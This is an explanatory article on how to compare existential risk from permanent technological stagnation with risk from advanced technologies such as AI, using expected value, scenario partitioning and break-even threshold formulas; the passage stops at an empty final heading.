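# Weighing Existential Risk from Stagnation against Existential Risk from Advanced Technology

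## Existential risk from stagnation and from technology

Weighing existential risk from stagnation against existential risk from advanced technology is a problem in decision theory and in the ethics of humanity's long-run future. An existential risk is, roughly, a risk that humanity will die out or permanently lose most of its potential. The problem arises because some actions that lower one such risk raise another. A worldwide ban on a dangerous technology removes the chance that the technology destroys everyone for as long as the ban holds. But it also leaves people exposed to older dangers that the technology might have dealt with, and it may lead to permanent stagnation. Lifting the ban lowers these risks but brings back the risk from the technology. Neither option is safe, so anyone choosing between them needs a way to compare the two risks.

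Most recent writers on the question have artificial intelligence (AI) in mind, but it also applies to engineered viruses and any other technology that could both do great good and cause an existential catastrophe.

### What counts as an existential catastrophe

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that threatens either to wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or to "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". His 2013 definition kept both parts but specified that the extinction must be premature and the potential must be for desirable development. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord shortened the definition to "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", which includes extinction because an extinct humanity has no potential left. An existential risk is the chance of such a catastrophe, judged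 by what people know at the time. Before the first atomic test, some people worried that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk because people then had to give the outcome some probability.

All of these definitions cover more than extinction, and all of them rely on the word "potential". In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) argues that if humanity's potential is the best future that remains possible, almost nothing destroys it. She imagines a totalitarian regime that takes over the world and has about a 99% chance of lasting until humanity dies out. The best future is still possible because the regime might fall, but the takeover surely counts as an existential catastrophe. She proposes measuring potential by expected value instead, which is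 the average value of the possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. She leans towards defining an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future, where the whole of that value is what an immediate and painless extinction would destroy. She leaves the fraction vague but says that 90% or 50% would be reasonable.

Permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never again advances far, can meet this test without killing anyone. Suppose extinction has a value of 0, the best outcomes have a value of 100, and the future as it now stands has an expected value of 60. If a permanently stagnant future is worth 1, stagnation would remove 59 of the 60 units that extinction would remove, or about 98%. The result depends on the value assigned to stagnation. Someone who thinks that a long and modest human future on Earth realises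 half of everything worth having will value stagnation at 50, which makes the loss only 10 of the 60 units, and will not call it a catastrophe.

Bostrom's account of existential risk included stagnation from the start. He used the term "crunch" for an outcome in which human life goes on in some form, but humanity permanently loses the chance to develop into something far beyond its present condition. Civilisation might collapse after people have used up the easily reached coal, oil and ores, and never recover. A world government might stop technological progress and have enough surveillance to put down every revolt. Or the remaining technical problems might be too hard to solve. In 2002 Bostrom judged a crunch much less probable than sudden extinction and advised readers not to let it dominate their thinking. But he added that crunches would need a closer look if technological and economic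 development slowed substantially. A deliberate halt to a major technology could well meet that condition.

Greaves notes that one form of stagnation, never settling other planets, is hard to describe as an event because it consists of something not happening. A collapse or a treaty that makes settlement much less likely is an event, and may count as an existential catastrophe. But if humanity were already almost certain to stagnate, stagnating would remove little expected value. The notable event would then be escaping stagnation, which Greaves, following Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt, calls an existential eucatastrophe. The difference in value between the two futures is the same under either label, and a choice between actions should depend on that difference.

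*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), an economic model of how technological progress affects survival, uses a definition of existential catastrophe narrower than the broad sense. It counts only events that kill everyone or permanently bring global welfare to about zero, so a comfortable plateau does not qualify. Whether human extinction must be a catastrophe is also disputed. *Why I reject the longtermist argument* points out that AI systems that destroyed humanity might build a civilisation of their own, replacing humanity rather than leaving the cosmos empty. Greaves allows that a takeover by another kind of being need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided that the successors are intelligent and sentient or at least bring about many lives that go well. Calling an outcome "extinction" or "stagnation" therefore does not settle how good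 or bad it would be.

Stagnation differs from delay, a temporary halt or slowdown after which development resumes, in being permanent. Bostrom classes a worldwide dark age as an endurable disaster, provided that it ends. He notes, however, that if much of what makes a future desirable is that people now alive get to share in it, then a smooth transition that came eighty years late would be an existential disaster, because nearly all of them would have died. He leaves the matter unresolved.

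### Lost value and prolonged exposure

People who warn against stagnation often make two claims together. The first is that stagnation is itself the catastrophe, because of everything humanity would forgo. The second is that stagnation prolongs humanity's exposure to hazards that better technology could remove, so that one of them eventually strikes.

Either claim can be true without the other. On Bostrom's view, a stagnant humanity that had somehow made itself perfectly safe would still have lost nearly everything. A halt that was sure to end after two centuries would forfeit little of a very long future, but it would still mean two more centuries under the threat of nuclear war. Facts about asteroids, arsenals and pathogens bear on how exposed humanity is, while how much it loses by never building a greater civilisation is a moral question on which moral theories disagree. *Existential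 risk is badly named*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum (a site for discussing how to do the most good), recommends discussing extinction and stagnation separately because many more moral theories give weight to extinction than to a plateau.

A medical example makes the claim about exposure more precise. A patient with a heart condition can have a dangerous operation or go untreated. If she goes untreated, she has a 3% chance of dying each year, given that she has survived until then. This yearly probability is her hazard rate, and the risk that accumulates from it while she stays in her condition is background risk. The operation carries a one-time 10% chance of killing her. This is transition risk, the risk of making a change. If she survives the operation, her hazard rate drops to 0.5% a year. Bostrom, who appears to have introduced the distinction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*,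 calls background risk "state risk" and transition risk "step risk".

Over one year, the patient has a 97% chance of surviving without treatment and just under 90% (0.90 × 0.995) with the operation. Over ten years, the operation is safer, with a survival chance of about 86% (0.90 × 0.995¹⁰) against about 74% (0.97¹⁰) without treatment. The two chances are equal a little after the fourth year. Which option is riskier therefore depends on how far ahead she is looking, and humanity may have reason to look very far ahead. At a constant hazard rate of one in a thousand per year, the chance of survival is about 37% after a thousand years and about 1 in 22,000 after ten thousand. It keeps falling towards zero unless the hazard rate comes down.

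The patient can also postpone the operation until surgeons get better at it, an option people easily overlook. Because this is only a delay, she runs the background risk only while she waits. If her illness kept her in bed for the rest of her life, she would lose a great deal even if it never killed her. As with the earlier claim about lost value, survival figures don't measure this loss.

The size of humanity's background risk is disputed. *Superintelligence 27*, a set of notes from a reading group on Bostrom's book, reports that he judged the state risk of life before advanced AI to be low relative to the step risk from AI itself. This was a large part of his reason for considering fast progress in computer hardware undesirable. Natural hazards offer little evidence against his view. By the figures in his 2002 paper, a body at least a kilometre across hits the Earth about once in 500,000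 years, and ending human life would probably take one 3 to 10 kilometres across. The annual risk of extinction from impacts is therefore less than two in a million. Apart from impacts, Bostrom thought there had probably been no significant existential risk before the middle of the twentieth century, when human-made hazards emerged. The danger of stagnation therefore depends heavily on when it begins. If humanity stagnated now, it would still have to live with nuclear arsenals, which did not exist in 1900.

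### Where the two sides begin

*Longtermists should worry about AI not being developed*, another essay on the same forum, gives a strong form of the case against stopping AI development. It accepts the longtermist premises that future people matter morally, that there could be a vast number of them, and that people now can influence how their lives go. It then argues that a really good long-run future (settlement of other star systems, an end to scarcity, protection from natural disasters) poses scientific and organisational problems far beyond unaided human ability. If advanced AI is in practice the only way to solve them, a future without it is one of perpetual stagnation. Humanity might live on for another 100,000 years at roughly its present level of welfare until a supervolcano or an asteroid wiped it out, and would have realised perhaps a billionth of the possible value. Compared with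 a future that realises half of that value, extinction loses 0.5 and stagnation loses 0.499999999, which is almost as much. A pause in AI development therefore carries its own risk, because it makes stagnation more likely.

The subtraction is correct, but the figure of a billionth is only an illustration, and the argument needs two further things that are harder to accept. It must assume that no slower route exists, so that without AI humanity would fail permanently rather than just take longer. It also needs an estimate of how often a pause becomes permanent, which the author does not give. The essay relies mainly on lost value, and the asteroid or supervolcano it mentions at the end adds little. At Bostrom's rate, the chance of even a one-kilometre impact in 100,000 years is below one in five, and he left supervolcanoes off his list of likely causes of extinction because he thought them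 too improbable.

Others see a halt as the cautious default. Sharpe (2025), in *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, argues that until safety, governance and verification catch up, it is rational not to build a superintelligence that outperforms people in every domain, and to fund narrower tools and defensive systems instead. He adds that humanity has declined to deploy dangerous technologies before and can do so again. *An open letter to EA and AI safety on decelerating AI* argues more bluntly that if everyone stopped building such systems tomorrow, nobody would need to worry about the disasters they might cause.

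This position often rests on a more theoretical argument. As a critic reconstructs it in *The standard case for delaying AI*, even a tiny reduction in existential risk is worth vastly more than faster progress, because an existential catastrophe would eliminate nearly all future value. This favours waiting if waiting only delays progress. But if the halt might never end, or if the background risk is high in the meantime, both waiting and proceeding carry existential risk, and the argument no longer favours either. Sharpe's "until" shows that he has a delay in mind, while the forum essay is about a world that never builds the technology. Much of their apparent disagreement is about whether a real halt would be temporary or permanent.

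In *Safe Stasis Fallacy*, Manheim (2024) argues against treating a halt as the default. The fallacy, which he takes from Lewis Anslow, is to assume that society will stay as it is if technology does. Opponents of nuclear power did not campaign for coal, but demand for energy kept growing, so their partial success led to more coal. Likewise, if AI progress stopped today, existing systems would remain in use. They would keep spreading disinformation and displacing workers, without the later productivity gains that might have paid for compensation. One reader, who had worked on regulation in both industries, replied that public hostility to nuclear power was probably what had made it so safe, and doubted that anyone could enforce an effective freeze on AI. Manheim answered that the nuclear case suggests the opposite, since public pressure seems to have stopped that technology.

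The coal example is good evidence that a halt causes harms its supporters did not intend. It does not show how large those harms would be in the present case, and dirtier air is far less severe than an existential catastrophe. Manheim calls the choice a "risk-risk tradeoff" and does not conclude that progress is safer. He leaves open whether to accelerate, favour protective technologies over dangerous ones, or shut the work down.

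### Putting both risks on one scale

Expected value provides a common measure for comparing the risks from stagnation and from technology. The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The example below uses invented values of 100 for a flourishing future, 1 for permanent stagnation and 0 for extinction, and assumes that delay doesn't make a flourishing future less valuable.

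| Action | Flourishing (100) | Permanent stagnation (1) | Extinction (0) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press on | 80% | 0% | 20% | 80 |
| Halt, often permanent | 60% | 30% | 10% | 60.3 |
| Halt, seldom permanent | 85% | 5% | 10% | 85.05 |

A halt cuts the risk of extinction by half in both of the lower rows. In the middle row it is still worse than pressing on by almost 20 units, because it has a 30% chance of never ending. In the bottom row that chance is only 5%, and halting is better by about 5 units. The technology is equally dangerous in every row, so a person could accept everything Sharpe believes about that danger and still have to oppose a halt if she thought it likely enough to become permanent. The sums are valid only because every future falls into exactly one column, which is easy to arrange in an invented table but takes more care with real forecasts.

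## Dividing the future into scenarios that do not overlap

The procedure begins with a list of possible futures, drawn up so that exactly one of them will happen. Scenarios are disjoint if at most one of them can happen. If the list also leaves no future out, the probabilities add up to 100%. For a choice about a dangerous technology, four scenarios are often enough:

- success, in which humanity survives and goes on to realise its potential;
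- technological catastrophe, in which the new technology wipes humanity out;
- other extinction, in which something else wipes humanity out while it waits for the technology;
- permanent stagnation.

Some futures seem to belong in two scenarios. In *Longtermists should worry about AI not being developed*, for example, humanity stagnates and eventually dies out in a natural disaster. Suppose there is a 10% chance that humanity stagnates, and in 4 of those 10 percentage points a natural disaster later kills everyone. Suppose there is also a 2% chance that a natural disaster kills everyone before humanity stagnates. If someone lists stagnation at 10% and natural extinction at 6%, they count the 4 points twice and get a 16% chance of losing the future instead of 12%.

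One way to prevent overlap is to classify each future by the first event that rules out success. If humanity stagnates permanently and an asteroid later destroys it, that future counts as stagnation, and the extinction only lowers the scenario's value. If the asteroid hits during a ban that people would later have lifted, the future counts as other extinction. Some cases will be hard to classify, such as an asteroid strike in the third century of a ban that might or might not have ended. The choice in these cases matters less than using the same rule to evaluate every action and giving each scenario a value that reflects the futures in it.

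*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), an economic analysis of whether scientific progress is worth its dangers, avoids overlap by fixing the order of events. Each year humanity either stays in its current "epistemic regime" (roughly, the period for which present knowledge is still a guide), with probability *p*, or leaves it. If it stays, a catastrophe destroys civilisation with probability *d*. A single year could in principle contain both a change of regime and a catastrophe, so the model assumes that the change comes first. This gives three scenarios whose probabilities sum to 1: humanity leaves the regime (1 − *p*), stays and suffers a catastrophe (*pd*), or stays and avoids one (*p*(1 − *d*)). If *p* is 90% and *d* is 10%, these probabilities are 10%, 9% and 81%. The model then subtracts the expected payoff of pausing science for a year from that of continuing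 it.

Published risk estimates also need to be checked for overlap before they go on such a list. In *The Precipice*, Ord gives his personal estimates of the chance that each of several hazards will cause an existential catastrophe within a century. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* notes that he means them to show only the right order of magnitude. Anyone who uses his figure for AI and lists the misuse of AI separately also has to check that the figure does not already include misuse, or some futures may be counted twice.

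### Probability differences

Suppose that a worldwide ban on a technology is in force and that acting means lifting it. The figures below are invented.

| Scenario | Without acting | With acting | Probability difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 84% | 85% | +1 |
| Technological catastrophe | 4% | 6% | +2 |
| Other extinction | 2% | 2% | 0 |
| Permanent stagnation | 10% | 7% | −3 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0 |

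The decision depends on the probabilities only through the last column. Its entries must sum to zero, because any probability that one scenario gains has to come from the others, so a nonzero sum reveals an error. Suppose acting removes 3 points of stagnation, 1.2 of which would have ended in natural disasters. Counting those 1.2 points again under natural extinction would credit acting with removing 4.2 points instead of 3, and the differences would sum to −1.2. The check misses any overlap that acting leaves unchanged, but such an overlap doesn't affect the comparison, since it adds the same amount to both sides.

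Let success be worth 1, extinction 0 and a stagnant future *s*. On net, lifting the ban moves three percentage points of probability away from stagnation, one to success and two to extinction. Expected value therefore changes by 0.01 × 1 + 0.02 × 0 − 0.03 × *s*, or 0.01 − 0.03*s*, which is positive only if *s* is less than one third. This is like offering a stagnant humanity a gamble with a one-in-three chance of success and a two-in-three chance of extinction.

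Stagnation is the larger risk in both columns, at 10% against 4% with the ban and 7% against 6% without it. Lifting the ban reduces the risk of stagnation by three percentage points and raises the other risk by two. But if a stagnant future is worth half as much as success, lifting the ban lowers expected value by 0.005.

*A critique of The Precipice* makes a related complaint about Ord's book. In its example, rogue AI has a one-in-six chance of causing extinction and an asteroid has a one-in-100,000 chance, so eliminating the AI risk would be at least 17,000 times as valuable as eliminating the asteroid risk. But people can rarely eliminate a risk, and the critique objects that Ord spends much of the book on the size of each risk and hardly any of it on how far effort would reduce it. Ord's default, when the risks are equally tractable or nobody knows which is more so, is to divide resources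 in proportion to each risk's share of the total. That is reasonable advice for dividing a budget, but it gives no guidance on an action that lowers one risk by raising another.

The example also shows why two scenarios are too few. Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb called Maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Lifting the ban raises that probability from 84% to 85% if stagnation counts as an existential catastrophe, but lowers it from 94% to 92% if stagnation counts as OK. Whether Maxipok supports lifting the ban therefore depends on how stagnation is classified, and neither calculation considers how valuable a stagnant future would be. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* rejects Maxipok on broader grounds, arguing that many interventions rival the reduction of existential risk in expected value, even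 for someone who cares above all about the long-run future.

A scenario needs to be split whenever its parts differ in value and the action changes their probabilities by different amounts. If lifting the ban made a comfortable plateau less likely and a ruined, hungry one more likely by the same amount, the total probability of stagnation would stay the same. Treating stagnation as a single scenario would therefore give a difference of zero and leave out the harm.

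### Why survival probabilities multiply

Humanity has to get past every hazard on the way to success, so its chance of success is the product of its chances of getting past each hazard in turn. *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates of human survival and travel speed* (2021) treats a civilisation's chance of expanding into the cosmos in this way. The paper's two-part version multiplies the chance that a civilisation survives until the necessary technology exists by the chance that it expands if it survives.

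The same method works for the table. Without acting, humanity has a 98% chance of escaping extinction from other causes. If it does, it has about a 90% chance (88/98) of avoiding stagnation, and if it avoids that too, about a 95% chance (84/88) of surviving the technology. Multiplying these gives an 84% chance of surviving all three. The table does not show the chance that the technology proves fatal once humanity has it, which is 4.5% without acting and 6.6% with acting. Even if lifting the ban had left that chance at 4.5%, the overall chance of technological catastrophe would have risen from 4% to about 4.1%, because more futures would have reached the technology.

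Survival probabilities also multiply over time, so a constant hazard rate drives the chance of survival towards zero. *Survival Strategies* (2008) shows that the product can level off above zero if the yearly chances improve fast enough. Suppose the chance of survival is 90% in the first year, about 94% in the second and about 96% in the third, and keeps improving on the same pattern. The chance of surviving forever is then about 77%, the same as the chance of surviving two and a half years at 90% a year.

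If humanity faces two independent risks, one of 50% and one of 10%, it survives both with probability 0.5 × 0.9, or 45%. The total risk is 55% rather than 60% because both would strike in 5% of futures. Cutting the 50% risk by five percentage points raises the chance of survival by 4.5 points (to 0.55 × 0.9), while cutting the 10% risk by the same amount raises it by only 2.5 (to 0.5 × 0.95). Reducing one risk helps only in futures where humanity survives the other, which is 90% of futures when the 50% risk is cut and 50% when the 10% risk is cut. So a person who gives a new technology a 50% chance of destroying humanity should count each point taken off an independent background risk as only half a point of survival.

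Independence is a strong assumption. *Beyond Simple Existential Risk* criticises the habit of treating AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war as nearly separate problems, and the arithmetic supports this criticism. If the 10% risk can strike only in futures that the 50% risk would have ended anyway, cutting it adds nothing to the chance of survival. If the two risks never strike in the same future, cutting either by five points adds the full five. The figure of 2.5, which assumes independence, lies halfway between these extremes. A list of scenarios that do not overlap doesn't need that assumption, since a war that leads to a reckless AI programme can be counted under technological catastrophe, but whoever assigns the probabilities has to have thought of that possibility.

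Multiplying the chances of surviving many separate risks can also mislead when there is little evidence about any of them. *Universal Doomsday* (2013), an analysis of civilisations' prospects, starts from complete ignorance about what fraction of civilisations survive each threat. Before any evidence, this gives an average survival chance of one half per threat and 1/2^*N* for *N* independent threats, or about one in a thousand for ten. But the result depends on how the threats are counted. Splitting "pandemics" into natural and engineered ones would halve humanity's estimated chance of survival, although nothing in the world had changed. When scenarios do not overlap, splitting one only divides its probability between the parts.

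### How people allocate money among extinction risks

In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) tested whether people allow for this multiplication. Each participant played the director of an organisation that works to reduce existential risk and divided a hypothetical $100 million among three independent risks. Participants saw the probability of each disaster and how much spending the whole budget on it would reduce that probability. They had to minimise the chance that any of the disasters would happen. The researchers built 120 such problems from random numbers and gave each participant six. They recruited adults in the United States through an online platform and kept those who passed a check question, which left 783 in the main experiment and 1,289 across two variants.

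If *s* is the chance of surviving a risk with no spending, *a* is the amount the whole budget would add to that chance, and *v* is the share of the budget spent on the risk, the chance of surviving it is *s* + *av*. The best allocation maximises the product of these chances across the three risks. Elga and colleagues prove that this allocation depends on each risk's ratio *s*/*a*. Money should go first to the risk with the lowest ratio, which rises as the risk receives money. Once it equals the next lowest ratio, the two risks share further money equally, and so on until the budget runs out.

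Suppose, with invented figures, that humanity has a 20% chance of surviving a pandemic, a 36% chance of surviving a war and an 80% chance of surviving an asteroid. Spending the whole budget on one risk would add 40 percentage points for the pandemic or the war, but only 10 for the asteroid. The ratios of survival chance to possible gain are therefore 0.5, 0.9 and 8. The first 40% of the budget goes to the pandemic, which raises its ratio to 0.9. The remaining 60% is divided equally between the pandemic and the war, with nothing spent on the asteroid. The chance of surviving all three rises from 5.8% to 18.4%, compared with 13.7% if the budget were split evenly three ways.

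Participants spread the money too evenly. On entropy, a measure of spread, their allocations averaged 1.03 and the best ones 0.83. They did favour risks that money could reduce a lot, but they gave too little to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive. The researchers fitted a simple rule that weighs these two considerations separately. Participants gave a weight of 0.97 to the baseline chance of survival and 2.39 to the effect of money, compared with 3.63 and 2.98 for the best allocations. If participants had been adding the survival chances instead of multiplying them, they should have put everything on the risk that money could reduce most, but they did not.

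The mistakes persisted in two reworded versions of the problems. One described spending as raising the chance of avoiding a disaster. The other also stated the factor by which the full budget would multiply that chance, which is all people need to rank the risks. In the second version, 59% of people failed the check question, compared with about a third elsewhere. Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision-makers complete allocations, each labelled with its effect on total risk, so that nobody has to compare the risks one by one.

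How much this matters in practice depends on the size of the risks. The study's random problems included survival chances as low as 1%. When Elga presented the study on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter objected that real extinction risks are small enough that people can just add up the reductions, and Elga largely agreed. If humanity has a 90% chance of surviving one risk and a 99% chance of surviving another, a small improvement in the 90% is worth 10% more than an equal improvement in the 99%. If the first chance is 80% instead, improving it is worth about 24% more. The correction is therefore minor for most natural hazards, but it is significant for someone who thinks the risk from AI is 50%.

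### Why averting every catastrophe can be a mistake

Catastrophes that people survive also interact through the cost of preventing them. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, study disasters such as pandemics, nuclear terrorism and severe climate change, each of which permanently cuts consumption by some fraction and may happen more than once. They measure the benefit of averting a catastrophe as the largest share of consumption that society would permanently give up to avert it, and the cost as the share it would have to give up. Society should avert a single catastrophe if the benefit exceeds the cost, but this test can fail when there are several, because each project leaves society poorer and makes the next sacrifice hurt more.

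Their rule works with utility, the welfare that people get from consumption. Let *w* be the share that society would be willing to give up and *τ* the share that it would have to. The benefit of averting a catastrophe is then *B* = (1 − *w*)^(1−*η*) − 1 and the cost is *K* = (1 − *τ*)^(1−*η*) − 1. The number *η*, which they take to be greater than 1, measures aversion to risk: the higher it is, the more a given loss hurts people who are already poor. Society should choose the set of catastrophes to avert that makes the following ratio largest:

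*V* = (1 + the sum of the *B*s) ÷ (the product of the terms 1 + *K*)

When society averts several catastrophes, the benefits add but the costs multiply. One of their examples has three catastrophes and sets *η* to 2. Society would give up half its consumption to avert catastrophe X, and averting it costs a third of consumption, so *B* is 1 and *K* is 0.5. For Y and Z, society would give up three eighths of its consumption to avert each one, and each costs a fifth to avert, so *B* is 0.6 and *K* is 0.25 for each.

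| Catastrophes averted | *V* |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
| Y or Z alone | 1.28 |
| X alone | 1.33 |
| X, Y and Z | 1.37 |
| X with either Y or Z | 1.39 |
| Y and Z | 1.41 |

Each catastrophe passes the ordinary test, but averting all three is not the best choice. Starting with the most valuable project and adding others one at a time also fails. This method goes from X to X and Y, then stops because adding Z would make things worse, so it never reaches the better choice of Y and Z. In general, one has to check every possible combination.

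The result depends on *η*. If utility is logarithmic (*η* = 1), the ordinary test is correct. Martin and Pindyck apply their rule to seven real hazards, using rough estimates that they describe as speculative. Under the rule, if *η* is 2, society should avert all of them except earthquakes and a climate catastrophe. If *η* is 4, it should avert the climate catastrophe but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes.

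A second danger can make preventing the first more valuable or less valuable, and the two studies differ on which. In a simple example from Martin and Pindyck, society would give up 33% of its consumption to avert a disaster that would halve its future consumption. If a second such disaster were also coming, society would give up 40% to avert just one of them, because a further fall hurts people more when they are already poorer. In the experiment by Elga and colleagues, a second danger makes preventing the first less valuable, because extinction would leave nobody to benefit. Treating extinction and a severe but survivable collapse as one scenario would therefore get the direction of the effect wrong for one of them.

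If a long ban on a major technology holds back growth, it is a large project in Martin and Pindyck's sense, because it leaves less money for vaccines, shelters and asteroid defences. A government that is considering both a ban and these defences should compare the possible packages, including the ban alone and the defences alone, and estimate the probability of every scenario under each.

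## Finding the probability at which acting breaks even

A government deciding whether to lift a ban on a technology may have a fair idea of how dangerous the technology is but very little idea of how likely humanity is to stagnate without it. It can still calculate how likely stagnation would have to be for lifting the ban to be worthwhile. At this threshold probability, lifting the ban and keeping it have the same expected value. The government then only has to judge whether the real probability is above or below the threshold, which is often easier than choosing a specific estimate.

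### The treatment threshold in medicine

Doctors face a similar choice when a patient might have a disease and they have no further test to offer. Treatment helps her if she has the disease and harms her if she doesn't. In 1975 the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out how probable the disease must be before treatment is worthwhile, and *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) restates their derivation.

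Let *B* be how much better off treatment makes someone who has the disease, and *C* how much worse off it makes someone who doesn't. If the probability of disease is *p*, treatment has an expected benefit of *pB* and an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*C*. The two are equal when *p* is *C*/(*B* + *C*), so the doctor should treat when the probability is higher than that. If treatment gives a sick patient ten more years of life and takes one year from a healthy one, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. A doctor who waits until the disease is more likely than not will fail to treat many patients who should be treated.

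In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer added the option of testing first, which produces two thresholds. The doctor should do nothing below the lower threshold, test between the two, and treat without testing above the higher one. If, in the same example, a perfectly accurate test harms the patient as much as losing 0.2 years of life, testing is the best choice when the probability of disease is between 2% and 80%. Below 2%, the disease is too unlikely to justify the harm of testing. Above 80%, too few patients are healthy for sparing them the treatment to justify testing everyone. The range is narrower for real tests because their results are sometimes wrong.

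Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that the formula gives the wrong threshold if the doctor counts the same probability twice. Their example is rivaroxaban, a drug that prevents blood clots, given to patients who have already had one. In a trial, 7.1% of patients on a placebo had another clot, compared with 1.3% of those on the drug, a reduction of about 81%. The drug also carried a 4.8% risk of bleeding. If a doctor defines the disease as having another clot, and also uses the 7.1% chance of another clot to work out how much the drug helps, the formula gives a threshold of 83%, and no guideline recommends anything close to that. Djulbegovic and colleagues instead take it as certain that these patients are prone to clots, and ask how likely another clot has to be to justify the drug. The threshold is then 4.8% divided by 81.2%, or 5.9%, for a patient who thinks a bleed is as bad as a clot, and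 4.4% for one who thinks a bleed is three quarters as bad.

### Acting against the threat of stagnation

To adapt the formula, let *p* be the probability that humanity will stagnate permanently if nobody acts. Acting prevents stagnation in a fraction *e* of the cases where it would otherwise happen, and has a probability *r* of causing a separate catastrophe. Assume for now that stagnation and catastrophe are both total losses, so avoiding both is worth 1 and any other outcome is worth 0. Assume also that the catastrophe is equally likely whether or not humanity would have stagnated without action.

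The "disease" is that humanity will stagnate unless someone acts. If humanity has it, doing nothing is worth 0. Acting leads to success with probability *e*(1 − *r*), because it has to prevent the stagnation and also avoid the catastrophe, so *B* is *e*(1 − *r*). If humanity doesn't have the disease, it would have succeeded anyway, and acting only lowers its chance of success from 1 to 1 − *r*. The harm *C* is therefore *r*, and acting is worthwhile when

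*p* > *r* / (*r* + *e*(1 − *r*))

With a 2% risk of catastrophe and an effectiveness of 50%, the threshold is 0.02/0.51, or about 3.9%. With a 30% risk and the same effectiveness, it is 0.30/0.65, or about 46%.

A simpler rule compares the risk of stagnation that acting removes, *pe*, with the risk of catastrophe it adds, *r*. Setting the two equal gives a threshold of *r*/*e*, which is close to the correct figure when *r* is small but can be far too high when *r* is large.

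| Risk of catastrophe (*r*) | Effectiveness (*e*) | Correct threshold | Shortcut (*r*/*e*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50% | 3.9% | 4% |
| 10% | 50% | 18% | 20% |
| 30% | 50% | 46% | 60% |
| 30% | 100% | 30% | 30% |
| 30% | 10% | 81% | 300% |

The third row shows what the shortcut gets wrong. If stagnation has a 50% chance, 50 out of 100 possible futures stagnate when nobody acts. Acting prevents stagnation in 25 of them, so 75 would succeed if there were no catastrophe. The catastrophe strikes 30% of those 75, which leaves 52.5 successes, slightly more than the 50 without acting. The shortcut subtracts 30 from 75 and gets 45. This is 7.5 too low because it also subtracts futures in which the catastrophe strikes a humanity that would have stagnated anyway, and the assumption of total loss already counts those as failures. When acting always prevents stagnation, there are no such futures, so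 the shortcut is exact.

The rivaroxaban calculation has the same form as the shortcut, and it is correct because a patient can have both a clot and a bleed, which is worse than having only one. But if stagnation and extinction each destroy everything of value, suffering both is no worse than suffering one.

The warning about counting twice applies here too. The probability of stagnation is already in *p*, so the benefit, *B*, has to be the benefit to a humanity that would otherwise be certain to stagnate. Suppose stagnation has a 10% chance, acting halves it, and *r* is 2%. Acting is worthwhile because it raises the chance of success from 90% to 93.1%, and the 10% is well above the threshold of 3.9%. If someone also multiplied *B* by 10%, the threshold would rise to 29%, and they would wrongly decide against acting.

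Few people think a stagnant future is worth nothing. If it is worth a fraction *s* of success, while the catastrophe still destroys everything, the threshold must be divided by 1 − *s*. If *s* is 0.5, stagnation loses only half the value, so it must be twice as likely to justify the same danger. The 3.9% threshold then rises to 7.8%, and the 46% threshold to 92%. If *s* is 0.6, the 46% threshold becomes 115%, so acting is not worthwhile even if humanity is otherwise certain to stagnate.

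### The highest technological risk worth accepting

People often disagree most about how dangerous the technology is. The question is then how dangerous it could be before humanity should refuse it. Suppose accepting the technology leads to extinction with probability *x* and to success otherwise, so its expected value is 1 − *x*.

If humanity refuses, it goes extinct from some other cause with probability *y*. If it survives, it has a chance *g* of succeeding later anyway, and otherwise it stagnates. Surviving is therefore worth *g* + (1 − *g*)*s* on average, and refusing is worth (1 − *y*) times that. Accepting the technology is the better choice when

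*x* < 1 − (1 − *y*)(*g* + (1 − *g*)*s*)

The table gives this limit when a stagnant future is worth a tenth of success.

| Extinction risk after refusing (*y*) | No chance of later success (*g* = 0) | *g* = 50% | *g* = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 46% | 6% |
| 20% | 92% | 56% | 24% |

The highest acceptable risk ranges from 6% to 92%, and most of the difference comes from *g*. If refusal is permanent, humanity gets only a tenth of what it could have had, even if it never goes extinct. A very high risk is then worth taking for a chance at the rest, and raising the extinction risk under refusal from 2% to 20% moves the limit by less than two percentage points. If refusal is almost certain to be temporary, the main danger in refusing is extinction in the meantime, so the same increase raises the limit from 6% to 24%. If humanity were guaranteed to succeed later as long as it survived,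 the limit would equal *y*.

So the danger from asteroids, pandemics and nuclear war matters most to the decision about whether to accept the technology when a refusal is likely to be temporary. Someone who expects a refusal to be permanent, and who places little value on a stagnant future, has almost enough reason to accept the technology without considering those dangers.

The formula also shows how confident a person has to be that refusal will not be permanent. Someone who thinks the technology has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and who sets *y* at 2% and *s* at 0.1, should refuse it only if they think a surviving humanity has more than a 91% chance of succeeding later. If they put the chance of it killing everyone at 50%, the threshold falls to 46%.

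If humanity would later succeed by building the same technology, *y* has to include the danger of building it then. Suppose a halt is certain to end, other hazards have a 2% chance of causing extinction before it ends, and building the technology afterward has a 5% chance of causing extinction. The total extinction risk from waiting is then 6.9% (1 − 0.98 × 0.95). If building the technology now carries a 10% risk, waiting is better. But if the technology would still carry a 10% risk after the halt, the total risk from waiting would be 11.8%, which is worse than building it now.

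### How a refusal can become permanent

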